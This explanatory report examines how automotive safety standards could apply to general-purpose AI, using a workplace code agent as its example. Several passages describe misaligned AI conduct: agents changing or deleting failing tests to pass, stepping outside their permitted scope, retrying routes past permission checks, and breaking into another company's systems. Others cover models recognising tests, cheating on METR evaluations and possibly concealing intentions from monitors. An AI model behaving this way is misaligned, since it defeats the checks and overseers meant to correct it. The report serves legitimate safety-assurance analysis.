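| The agent's account can open only the systems named in its scope | Inspect the account's permissions |
| The agent cannot read any passwords | Search the files it can open |
| A person approves each change before release | Inspect the release settings |
| The tasks resemble those in the supplier's tests | No agreed method |

The first three checks are routine for a software company. The fourth is difficult because the company would need a description of the supplier's test tasks and a way to measure how similar its own tasks are to them. A chipmaker can give a temperature range, but nobody has an equivalent for programming tasks.

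Proposals for frontier safety cases have paid less attention to the relationship between suppliers and customers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines "developer" to exclude companies that build products on frontier systems. A supplier's safety case could therefore be sound while a customer gives the agent permissions the supplier never considered. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organizations around it, so assessing the model alone is not enough.

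European law comes closer to the automotive method. The EU AI Act requires most suppliers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the model's capabilities and limits. This information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the format and maximum size of its inputs. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, includes a form for recording it.

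For models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, the Code also calls for a report in which the supplier justifies why the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble a chipmaker's assumptions, but the report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to every customer. Unlike ISO 26262, the Code does not require each customer to check the conditions.

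The Code's drafters worked from the AI Act and from safety policies that AI companies had already published, so the Code resembles the car standards without any documented influence from them. The same is true of OpenAI's response to the Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which OpenAI presents as an account of how its practices align with the Code and with Californian law. The framework includes ISO 42001, a general standard for managing AI in an organization, among its influences.

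### Data requirements for a model that learns from almost everything

Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 must trace dataset requirements to safety requirements. This method does not suit the first stage of training a language model, when the supplier trains it on trillions of words for uses that nobody has listed. The supplier can remove some harmful or inaccurate text, but it cannot derive the contents of the whole dataset from one product's safety requirements.

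Traceability is more practical in later training. Coding agents learn partly by reinforcement learning in practice environments, each of which contains a task, a simulated workspace and a program that grades the result. If a grader gives full marks whenever the tests pass, the agent can earn them by changing the tests. Developers could trace a data requirement for the code agent as follows:

1. **Safety requirement:** the agent does not act outside its scope.
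2. **Possible defect:** an environment rewards an out-of-scope shortcut.
3. **Data requirement:** no environment gives a higher score for such a shortcut than for stopping to ask.
4. **Check:** reviewers search the environments for shortcuts and correct the graders.

OpenAI's guidelines already include checks of this kind. According to 卜, they call for automated and manual review of training data and for agents that find and repair defective environments. To match Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, OpenAI would also have to link each check to a safety requirement and keep a record of it as evidence. Clause 11 would need to be extended to cover reinforcement learning, which is missing from its list of learning methods.

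Sampling training environments gives only limited reassurance. If reviewers inspect 3,000 randomly chosen environments and find no rewarded shortcuts, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 environments contain one. In a collection of 100,000, almost 100 could still contain one, and nobody knows how many it takes to teach the agent a bad habit. The company that buys the model usually cannot inspect any of the environments.

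### Field monitoring and approval after changes

AI suppliers often organize field monitoring and approval separately. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 links them, so a developer who learns of a problem in the field can return to the approval process.

A supplier that runs a language model on its own servers can collect field data more easily than a carmaker can, within the limits of its customers' privacy. It loses this advantage if it lets anyone download the model.

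Deciding when a change requires new approval is harder. The code agent changes whenever its supplier updates the model or the company gives it another tool or rewrites its standing instructions. The company should therefore use a fixed version of the model and repeat its scope tests after any of these changes. Good results for an old version are not enough. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment than its predecessor.

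OpenAI's training guidelines have a similar rule for new knowledge. If the company finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, it must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. Clause 14 requires carmakers to re-evaluate their assurance arguments for much the same reason.

OpenAI has also proposed using capability as a trigger for approval. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set limit. OpenAI favours a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in combination with other tests. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

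Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for the code agent. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare across laboratories. Perplexity would also stay the same if the company gave the agent a new password, even though the risk might rise sharply.

### The code agent from requirement to operation

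The company could combine these methods in a plan like the one below, in which all the figures are invented. The text limit is in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| Step | Plan for the code agent | Are the instructions clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Input space, format | Text of up to 200,000 tokens from three named code repositories and a fixed set of tools | Yes |
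| Input space, content | Repairs and small features that staff request, plus any tickets, comments and manuals the agent reads | Only partly, because outsiders can write some of this text |
| Safety requirement | In at most one task out of 10,000 does the agent change anything outside its written scope without an employee's prior approval | Yes |
| **Test evidence** | **Tasks in a copy of the company's systems, including some with passwords within reach** | **No, because nobody knows the right mix of tasks** |
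| Fallback | A conventional program blocks the action, restores the last stable state and calls an employee | Yes |
| Operating measures | Permanent logs, a count of blocked actions, a pause after any unanswered alert, and new tests after each change | Mostly |

The company can't practically gather the test evidence the plan requires. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 independent tasks without a violation. At 500 tasks a day, testing each new version would take 60 days. Even then, most of those tasks would give the agent no reason to leave its scope.

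Testing the triggering condition directly is faster. If one task in 20 has both a password within reach and the permitted route blocked, the company can meet its target by showing that the agent oversteps in fewer than one in 500 such tasks. That takes about 1,500 tasks, or three days.

The saving depends on the one-in-20 figure. Carmakers can estimate how common a driving situation is from traffic data and the VDA's catalogue. The company has no such catalogue for its agent, and the figure changes with the agent's tools and permissions. If the condition became four times as common, an agent that had only just passed would overstep in one out of 2,500 tasks. A model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which a pedestrian detector does not do.

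The fallback is clearer because engineers can specify a permission program completely, as they can the voltage monitor in the battery example. Suppose the agent attempts an out-of-scope action in one task out of 100, and the permission program fails to stop one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, an out-of-scope action gets through in one task out of 10,000, which meets the target.

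That calculation allows only one attempt per task. An agent that keeps trying to finish might try ten different routes. If each had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%, and the combined rate would rise to about one in 1,000. Road hazards don't search for gaps in this way, although one such as fog can blind two sensors at once. In 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI drew the related lesson that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

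Human approval has limits too. If each of the 500 daily tasks involves 20 actions, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of those actions, employees will receive about 100 needless approval requests a day. If the agent attempts one out-of-scope action in every 100 tasks, they will receive only about five requests that need their attention. People who approve requests out of habit may approve those five as well.

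Stopping is usually safer for a code agent than for a car on a motorway, but an agent that stops abruptly while moving customer records to a new database could leave both databases incomplete. The fallback therefore has to restore the earlier state, and the company has to test that the fallback can do this.

The plan also covers only the written scope, so the agent could stay inside its permitted folder and still delete the failing test. A requirement to "do only what staff meant" would cover this, but two reviewers might disagree about whether the agent had met it. Developers therefore cannot write reliable pass/fail criteria to test against.

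### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the general report on AI in safety functions, sets usage levels based on the AI's job, which can help decide how much of this work each use needs. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, Level B covers AI that helps engineers develop one, and Level C covers AI that can affect safety indirectly. These levels suit a general-purpose product because the same language model could be at Level A in one company and Level B in another.

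ISO relates the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 to Levels A and C. An agent that writes brake software would be at Level B, so the guidance would not cover it, even though its mistakes could end up in cars on the road. The brake developers would have to find those mistakes through ordinary reviews and tests under ISO 26262.

The report's technology classes are less helpful for language models. In Class II, existing safety standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that fill the gap. In Class III, they know of no adequate methods. A language model that steers a car would probably belong in Class III today, so its developer would learn from the classification that there is a problem but not how to solve it.

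ISO/PAS 8800 is documented as drawing on the report, rather than the reverse. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is planned in three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. Its similarities to the car standards come largely from IEC 61508, the parent of ISO 26262, so they do not show that its drafters copied the car industry. Like the report, it concerns AI in functional safety, so it does not cover an office code agent with no safety function.

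### Foundation models inside vehicles

Some driving systems now use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, so carmakers are directly testing whether these methods carry over. In 2024, Waymo published EMMA, a research system that uses a version of Google's Gemini model to turn camera images into a planned path. Waymo's researchers acknowledged that EMMA could process only a few frames at a time, did not use laser scanners or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

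With a car, unlike with the code agent, engineers have already analysed the hazards, stated the operating conditions and measured the brakes' performance, and they can surround the model with conventional software. Nvidia describes a driving system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a conventional safety stack runs alongside an end-to-end network. This resembles the safety envelope that Salay and colleagues recommended, although they advised against using end-to-end networks.

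The assurance argument also adapts to such a system. In their work with Wayve, Chen and colleagues divide the argument for an end-to-end network into requirements, testing and post-release phases. They examine each phase under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Training data would naturally come under materials. A company that trains its own network can describe those data, but a carmaker that buys a foundation model may know little about them.

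A carmaker can measure how long a language model takes to respond and reject the model if it is too slow. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during each second that a slow response delays the steering. The carmaker has no comparable way to measure whether the supplier's training gave the model suitable priorities. The automotive methods therefore work best when the model has a narrow job and the rest of the car can limit its mistakes.

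Some of these models will run in data centres, where ISO/PAS 8800 serves only as a reference for AI that has no safety guidance of its own. ISO's two examples of AI outside the vehicle that can affect its safety are systems that detect objects for the car and systems that monitor cars in the field. A language model that advises a car from a data centre would also fit this description, but a bank's code agent would not. A developer who applies the document to the bank's agent must first do the missing hazard analysis.

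The offer may matter less if the AI industry writes its own guidance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

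## Which assumptions fail for general-purpose AI?

The road-vehicle standards depend on assumptions that engineers seldom need to question, for example that carmakers know where people will use their cars, roughly how much harm one accident can do, and how safely humans drive. Seven of these assumptions are weaker for a general-purpose model, and some don't fully hold even for cars.

### A bounded domain of use

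An automated car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather conditions and speeds that its developers designed it for. The developers only have to show that the car is safe within those limits, and the car can help enforce them by measuring its speed and checking its position on a map.

A chatbot's users, rather than its supplier, choose its tasks. They can ask for a poem or ask about a drug overdose in the same text box. The supplier can prohibit some uses in its terms, but it cannot detect them that way.

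Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, argued that the number of possible applications had made the risks of such models intractable to evaluate. She proposed that developers and auditors define an ODD for each deployment, under five headings:

| Category | What the assessor considers |
|---|---|
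| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance |
| Users and agents | People who use, oversee or build the system, or whom it affects |
| Vector | Where in the system harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race and others |
| Assets | What the organization must protect, such as data, money or equipment |

Assessors go through the combinations and record the hazards they find. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a program looks for skin cancer in pictures, but its training data do not properly represent some groups, so it is more likely to miss a cancer when a doctor uses it on a patient who is not white. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, or "critical" (the second of four severity levels) and "probable" (the second of five frequency levels). The developers then reduce the risk, rate it again and repeat until no undesirable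 risk remains.

A supplier that wants to sell one model in several fields needs an assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design and has no procedure for "generic" vehicles. She thinks it is unproductive to assume that a general model must first be evaluated for every conceivable task. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* also uses the operational design domain (ODD) in a method for assessing systems under the EU AI Act.

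The proposal works well for a product with one job, like the skin-cancer program. Even for a single application, though, the main entries under Khlaaf's other four headings give 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations, so assessors face the same problem as developers who try to cover every combination of weather and road sign. The entries are also much vaguer than a speed limit, since "Law" includes both drafting a letter and advising a judge on bail. An AI assistant for lawyers cannot measure whether a question is within its domain the way a car measures its speed, so the company would probably need a second trained model to decide. The proposal offers little to the supplier of a general chatbot, because the chatbot is intended for almost any use.

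### Hazards that engineers can list

A car acts on the world mainly by steering, accelerating and braking, so analysts can work through the ways each could go wrong, as Becker and colleagues did for a brake system.

The harm from one crash is also limited. ISO 26262's highest severity rating, S3, does not distinguish one death from five, but this rarely matters because few crashes kill many people. A bad software update could affect thousands of cars, but they would crash separately, and the manufacturer could withdraw the update after the first few accidents.

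A language model's effects depend on what people and other programs do with its output. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that complex systems often fail because of unexpected interactions between components that each work correctly. Engineers overlook such failures when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. This mistake is easy to make with AI that uses natural language, because it becomes more deeply involved in the organization around it than its developers may expect.

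Better methods of hazard analysis can help. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts with the losses people want to prevent and examines how the controls on a system, including human ones, could fail to prevent them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a program that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognized hazards in both. These findings are a good reason to use STPA, but they also show that people had proposed such systems without knowing all their hazards, and nobody can say how many remain.

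A longer list of hazards would not limit the size of the harm. Khlaaf's highest severity category, "catastrophic", runs from a single death to irreversible environmental damage. A company can sometimes set a limit, for example by capping its payment agent's transfers at £500 a day so that a mistake cannot bankrupt the company. But a supplier whose model gives advice cannot similarly limit what readers do with that advice.

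Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on resilience, meaning recovery after a failure, for more general systems. They acknowledge that resilience does not directly suit systems whose failures would be irreversible. For those systems, they suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses and give early warning.

### Exposures that repeat

Cars encounter pedestrians millions of times a day, so engineers can estimate how often a detector misses one. They can then use the rule of three to calculate how much failure-free testing they need to support a target failure rate.

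Suppose society would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model, across all its users, causes a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that the model meets this target, its supplier would need 30,000 years of worldwide use without a catastrophe.

Counting tasks instead of years does not help. If the model performs a billion tasks a year, a test of 10 million tasks without a catastrophe shows only that the rate is below three in 10 million, which would still allow up to 300 catastrophes a year. Developers also could not run a realistic test until the model failed, because that would cause a catastrophe.

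Other industries have this problem too. Bloomfield and Rushby say that critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, which testing alone cannot show. Engineers therefore also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, where developers arrive at a system's behaviour by experiment. Khlaaf's method does not cover how to estimate likelihood, which she calls an open problem, so "probable" in the skin-cancer example is a judgement rather than a measurement.

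Developers can instead count events that might lead to a catastrophe, much as carmakers count needless braking instead of collisions. Suppose a model makes one dangerous attempt a year. To meet the target, no more than one attempt in 10,000 may succeed, and showing this takes 30,000 failed attempts. Those would take 30,000 years to occur in normal use, but developers could stage them against a conventional safeguard in a copy of the system. The results would be useful evidence if the staged attempts resembled real ones. Staging would not help where the only safeguard is the model's tendency not to make dangerous attempts, or where nobody knows what such an attempt would look like.

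### Nobody trying to cause the harm

ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, but it excludes cyberattacks, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and "feature abuse", ISO's term for deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. ISO 34502, a framework for evaluating automated driving on limited-access highways, excludes both misuse and cybersecurity (ISO, 2022).

This division suits cars. Hardly any drivers want their car to crash, and an attacker usually has to break into the electronics first.

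ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is meant to keep vehicles free from unreasonable cybersecurity risk, according to Packt's *A tale of two standards*. Analysts list possible threats and rate the impact of each. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, explains that analysts judge harm to people on the scale used for ASILs, and also consider financial, operational and privacy damage. They rate how feasible an attack is rather than exposure, for instance from the time, expertise and equipment the attack would take. Manufacturers must also prepare for vulnerabilities discovered after release.

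If a standards body copied the car industry's division between safety and security standards, it could leave deliberate misuse, one of the main risks of general-purpose models, without a standard. For example, a fraudster can open an account and ask a language model for a convincing letter to a pensioner, and the model may write it as it would any other letter. ISO 21448, the safety standard, would exclude this as feature abuse. ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard, would offer little because the fraudster has not exploited a security vulnerability.

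Deliberate misuse also makes estimates of how often failures will occur less reliable. Fog does not become more frequent after it causes a crash, but if one wording in 100,000 produces a harmful answer, a person who finds it can use it every time and publish it for others.

The remedy is to analyse accidents and misuse together. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. She considers safety frameworks better suited to harms that a model causes, and treats a threat as one type of hazard, so the same assessment can cover both fraud and bad advice given to an honest user. For fraud, an attack feasibility rating would be more suitable than a failure rate. The rating would need frequent revision because AI itself reduces the time and expertise that an attack requires. The supplier also cannot correct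 copies of the model that it has let people download.

### The same behaviour in a test as in use

A test is useful only if the product behaves the same way afterwards. This assumption has already failed in the car industry. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and use their full pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers had discovered the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring exhaust while the cars were driven on the road.

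Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code on purpose, but language models can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming them to, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the model.

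The 12 models' answers scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the same measure that researchers use to compare runtime monitors. Guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then behave differently. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound, but they did not test their assumption that the models answered honestly. Their examples of real use came from public sources and may differ from a supplier's own traffic.

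*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models examined, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering this kind of activity changed models' safety-relevant behaviour. Evaluation awareness can therefore affect test results, though how much is still unclear.

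Some evaluators already discount results for this reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed.

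A model can also distort a test by cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

METR defines cheating as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

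| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. If a standard required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first scoring rule and covered under the other two.

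METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had also caught overt misbehaviour and OpenAI had reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. By contrast, engineers can treat fewer errors by a new pedestrian detector on a good test set as evidence of improvement, because they don't have to consider whether it is hiding errors.

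The Volkswagen case suggests measuring behaviour in real use. Suppliers can also make tests more realistic by taking real conversations and having a new model write the final reply. But Li and colleagues found that the original model still affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. Conventional safeguards depend less on whether the model recognizes a test. A program that blocks payments over £500 works the same way in either case, although the model may try different things.

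### A human benchmark

Regulators can compare an automated car with human drivers because both do the same job on the same roads, and authorities have counted crashes for decades. The UN's "competent and careful human driver" standard and Waymo's crash comparison depend on this.

Some language-model products have a human equivalent too, such as a translator or a clerk, but a lower average error rate can still be misleading. Suppose doctors each miss 2% of the cases of a disease, but not the same ones, while a model misses only 1%, always in patients with the same unusual symptoms. Those patients cannot get a useful second opinion at another clinic that relies on the same model.

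Many uses of general-purpose AI have no human equivalent. No person has ever held private conversations with 100 million people, so there is no record of how much harm such a person would do. For misuse, the natural measure is how much more a fraudster could achieve with the model than without it, often called "marginal risk". But the baseline changes whenever a competitor releases a model, so each supplier could truthfully report that it had added little to the existing risk while the total kept rising.

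Safety engineers can sometimes set risk limits without a human benchmark. Aircraft regulators set absolute limits on failures of equipment whose job no person could do, and the EU's indicative death rate for fully automated vehicles is also absolute. An authority could set such limits on deaths or financial losses from general-purpose AI. Manipulation and discrimination, which Khlaaf includes among the harms to assess, are much harder to count. She warns that tolerable risk is difficult to determine for AI because its failures are new and unpredictable.

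### A technology that stays the same

ISO took more than three years to draft ISO/PAS 8800. Carmakers can tolerate such delays partly because roads, human bodies and braking distances hardly change. Driving software changes faster, and end-to-end networks reached customers' cars while the committee was still drafting the standard. ISO already lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision.

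Language models change faster still. METR (2026) described a steady exponential increase in time horizons, which METR had originally estimated, in 2025, to double about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would grow almost 50-fold during the 39 months that ISO needed for ISO/PAS 8800.

Tests can also become obsolete before a committee finishes drafting a standard that names them. In the same January update, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Five months later, METR could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from the enlarged set.

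A standards body can put lasting duties in the standard and leave the tests to a separate document that evaluators revise every few months. The duty to trace data requirements to safety requirements, for example, does not depend on how capable a model is. ISO plans a similar division for its new ISO 8800 series. The disadvantage is that assessors could compare this year's models with last year's only if somebody ran the old models through the new tests.

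### Narrower products or deeper access

Many of these difficulties shrink if a company narrows what the model does. For example, an AI system might only sort a company's invoices and approve small payments. Its inputs are limited, engineers can list most of its hazards, and a payment cap reduces the possible loss. Because it handles thousands of invoices, engineers can estimate its error rate and compare it with a clerk's. They would still have to deal with forged invoices and model updates.

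Khlaaf's case for this approach also rests on a distinction between safety and value alignment. She treats alignment as a type of system requirement because it concerns whether a system does what people intend. A system can do what they intend and still cause harm, so evidence that a model is aligned cannot replace a hazard analysis of the product.

METR worries that more capable agents might learn to get around the limits a company sets. It wants evidence that future models are not merely becoming better at evading monitoring. METR argues that a traditional evaluation before release cannot provide this evidence, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. It also values OpenAI's monitoring of internal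 use and its willingness to share incidents. The car standards include a close counterpart to field monitoring, but they give little help in judging whether a model is concealing something.

Bloomfield and Rushby place these approaches on a spectrum. At the "dependability" end, engineers do not rely on the model to behave well and surround it with guards, much as they do when using software of uncertain origin in a critical system. At the "trustworthiness" end, they seek assurance in the model itself by training and examining it carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards but accept that both approaches are necessary where a guard needs AI to interpret its surroundings. For example, a simple program can check the total on an invoice but cannot detect manipulation in a letter.

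A company therefore needs more evidence about the model itself when its safeguards might not work if the model acted against them. A payment cap would still work, but having an employee approve the model's proposals might not be enough, because the model also writes the explanations the employee relies on.

Only the supplier can give outsiders the access that this second kind of evidence requires. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.
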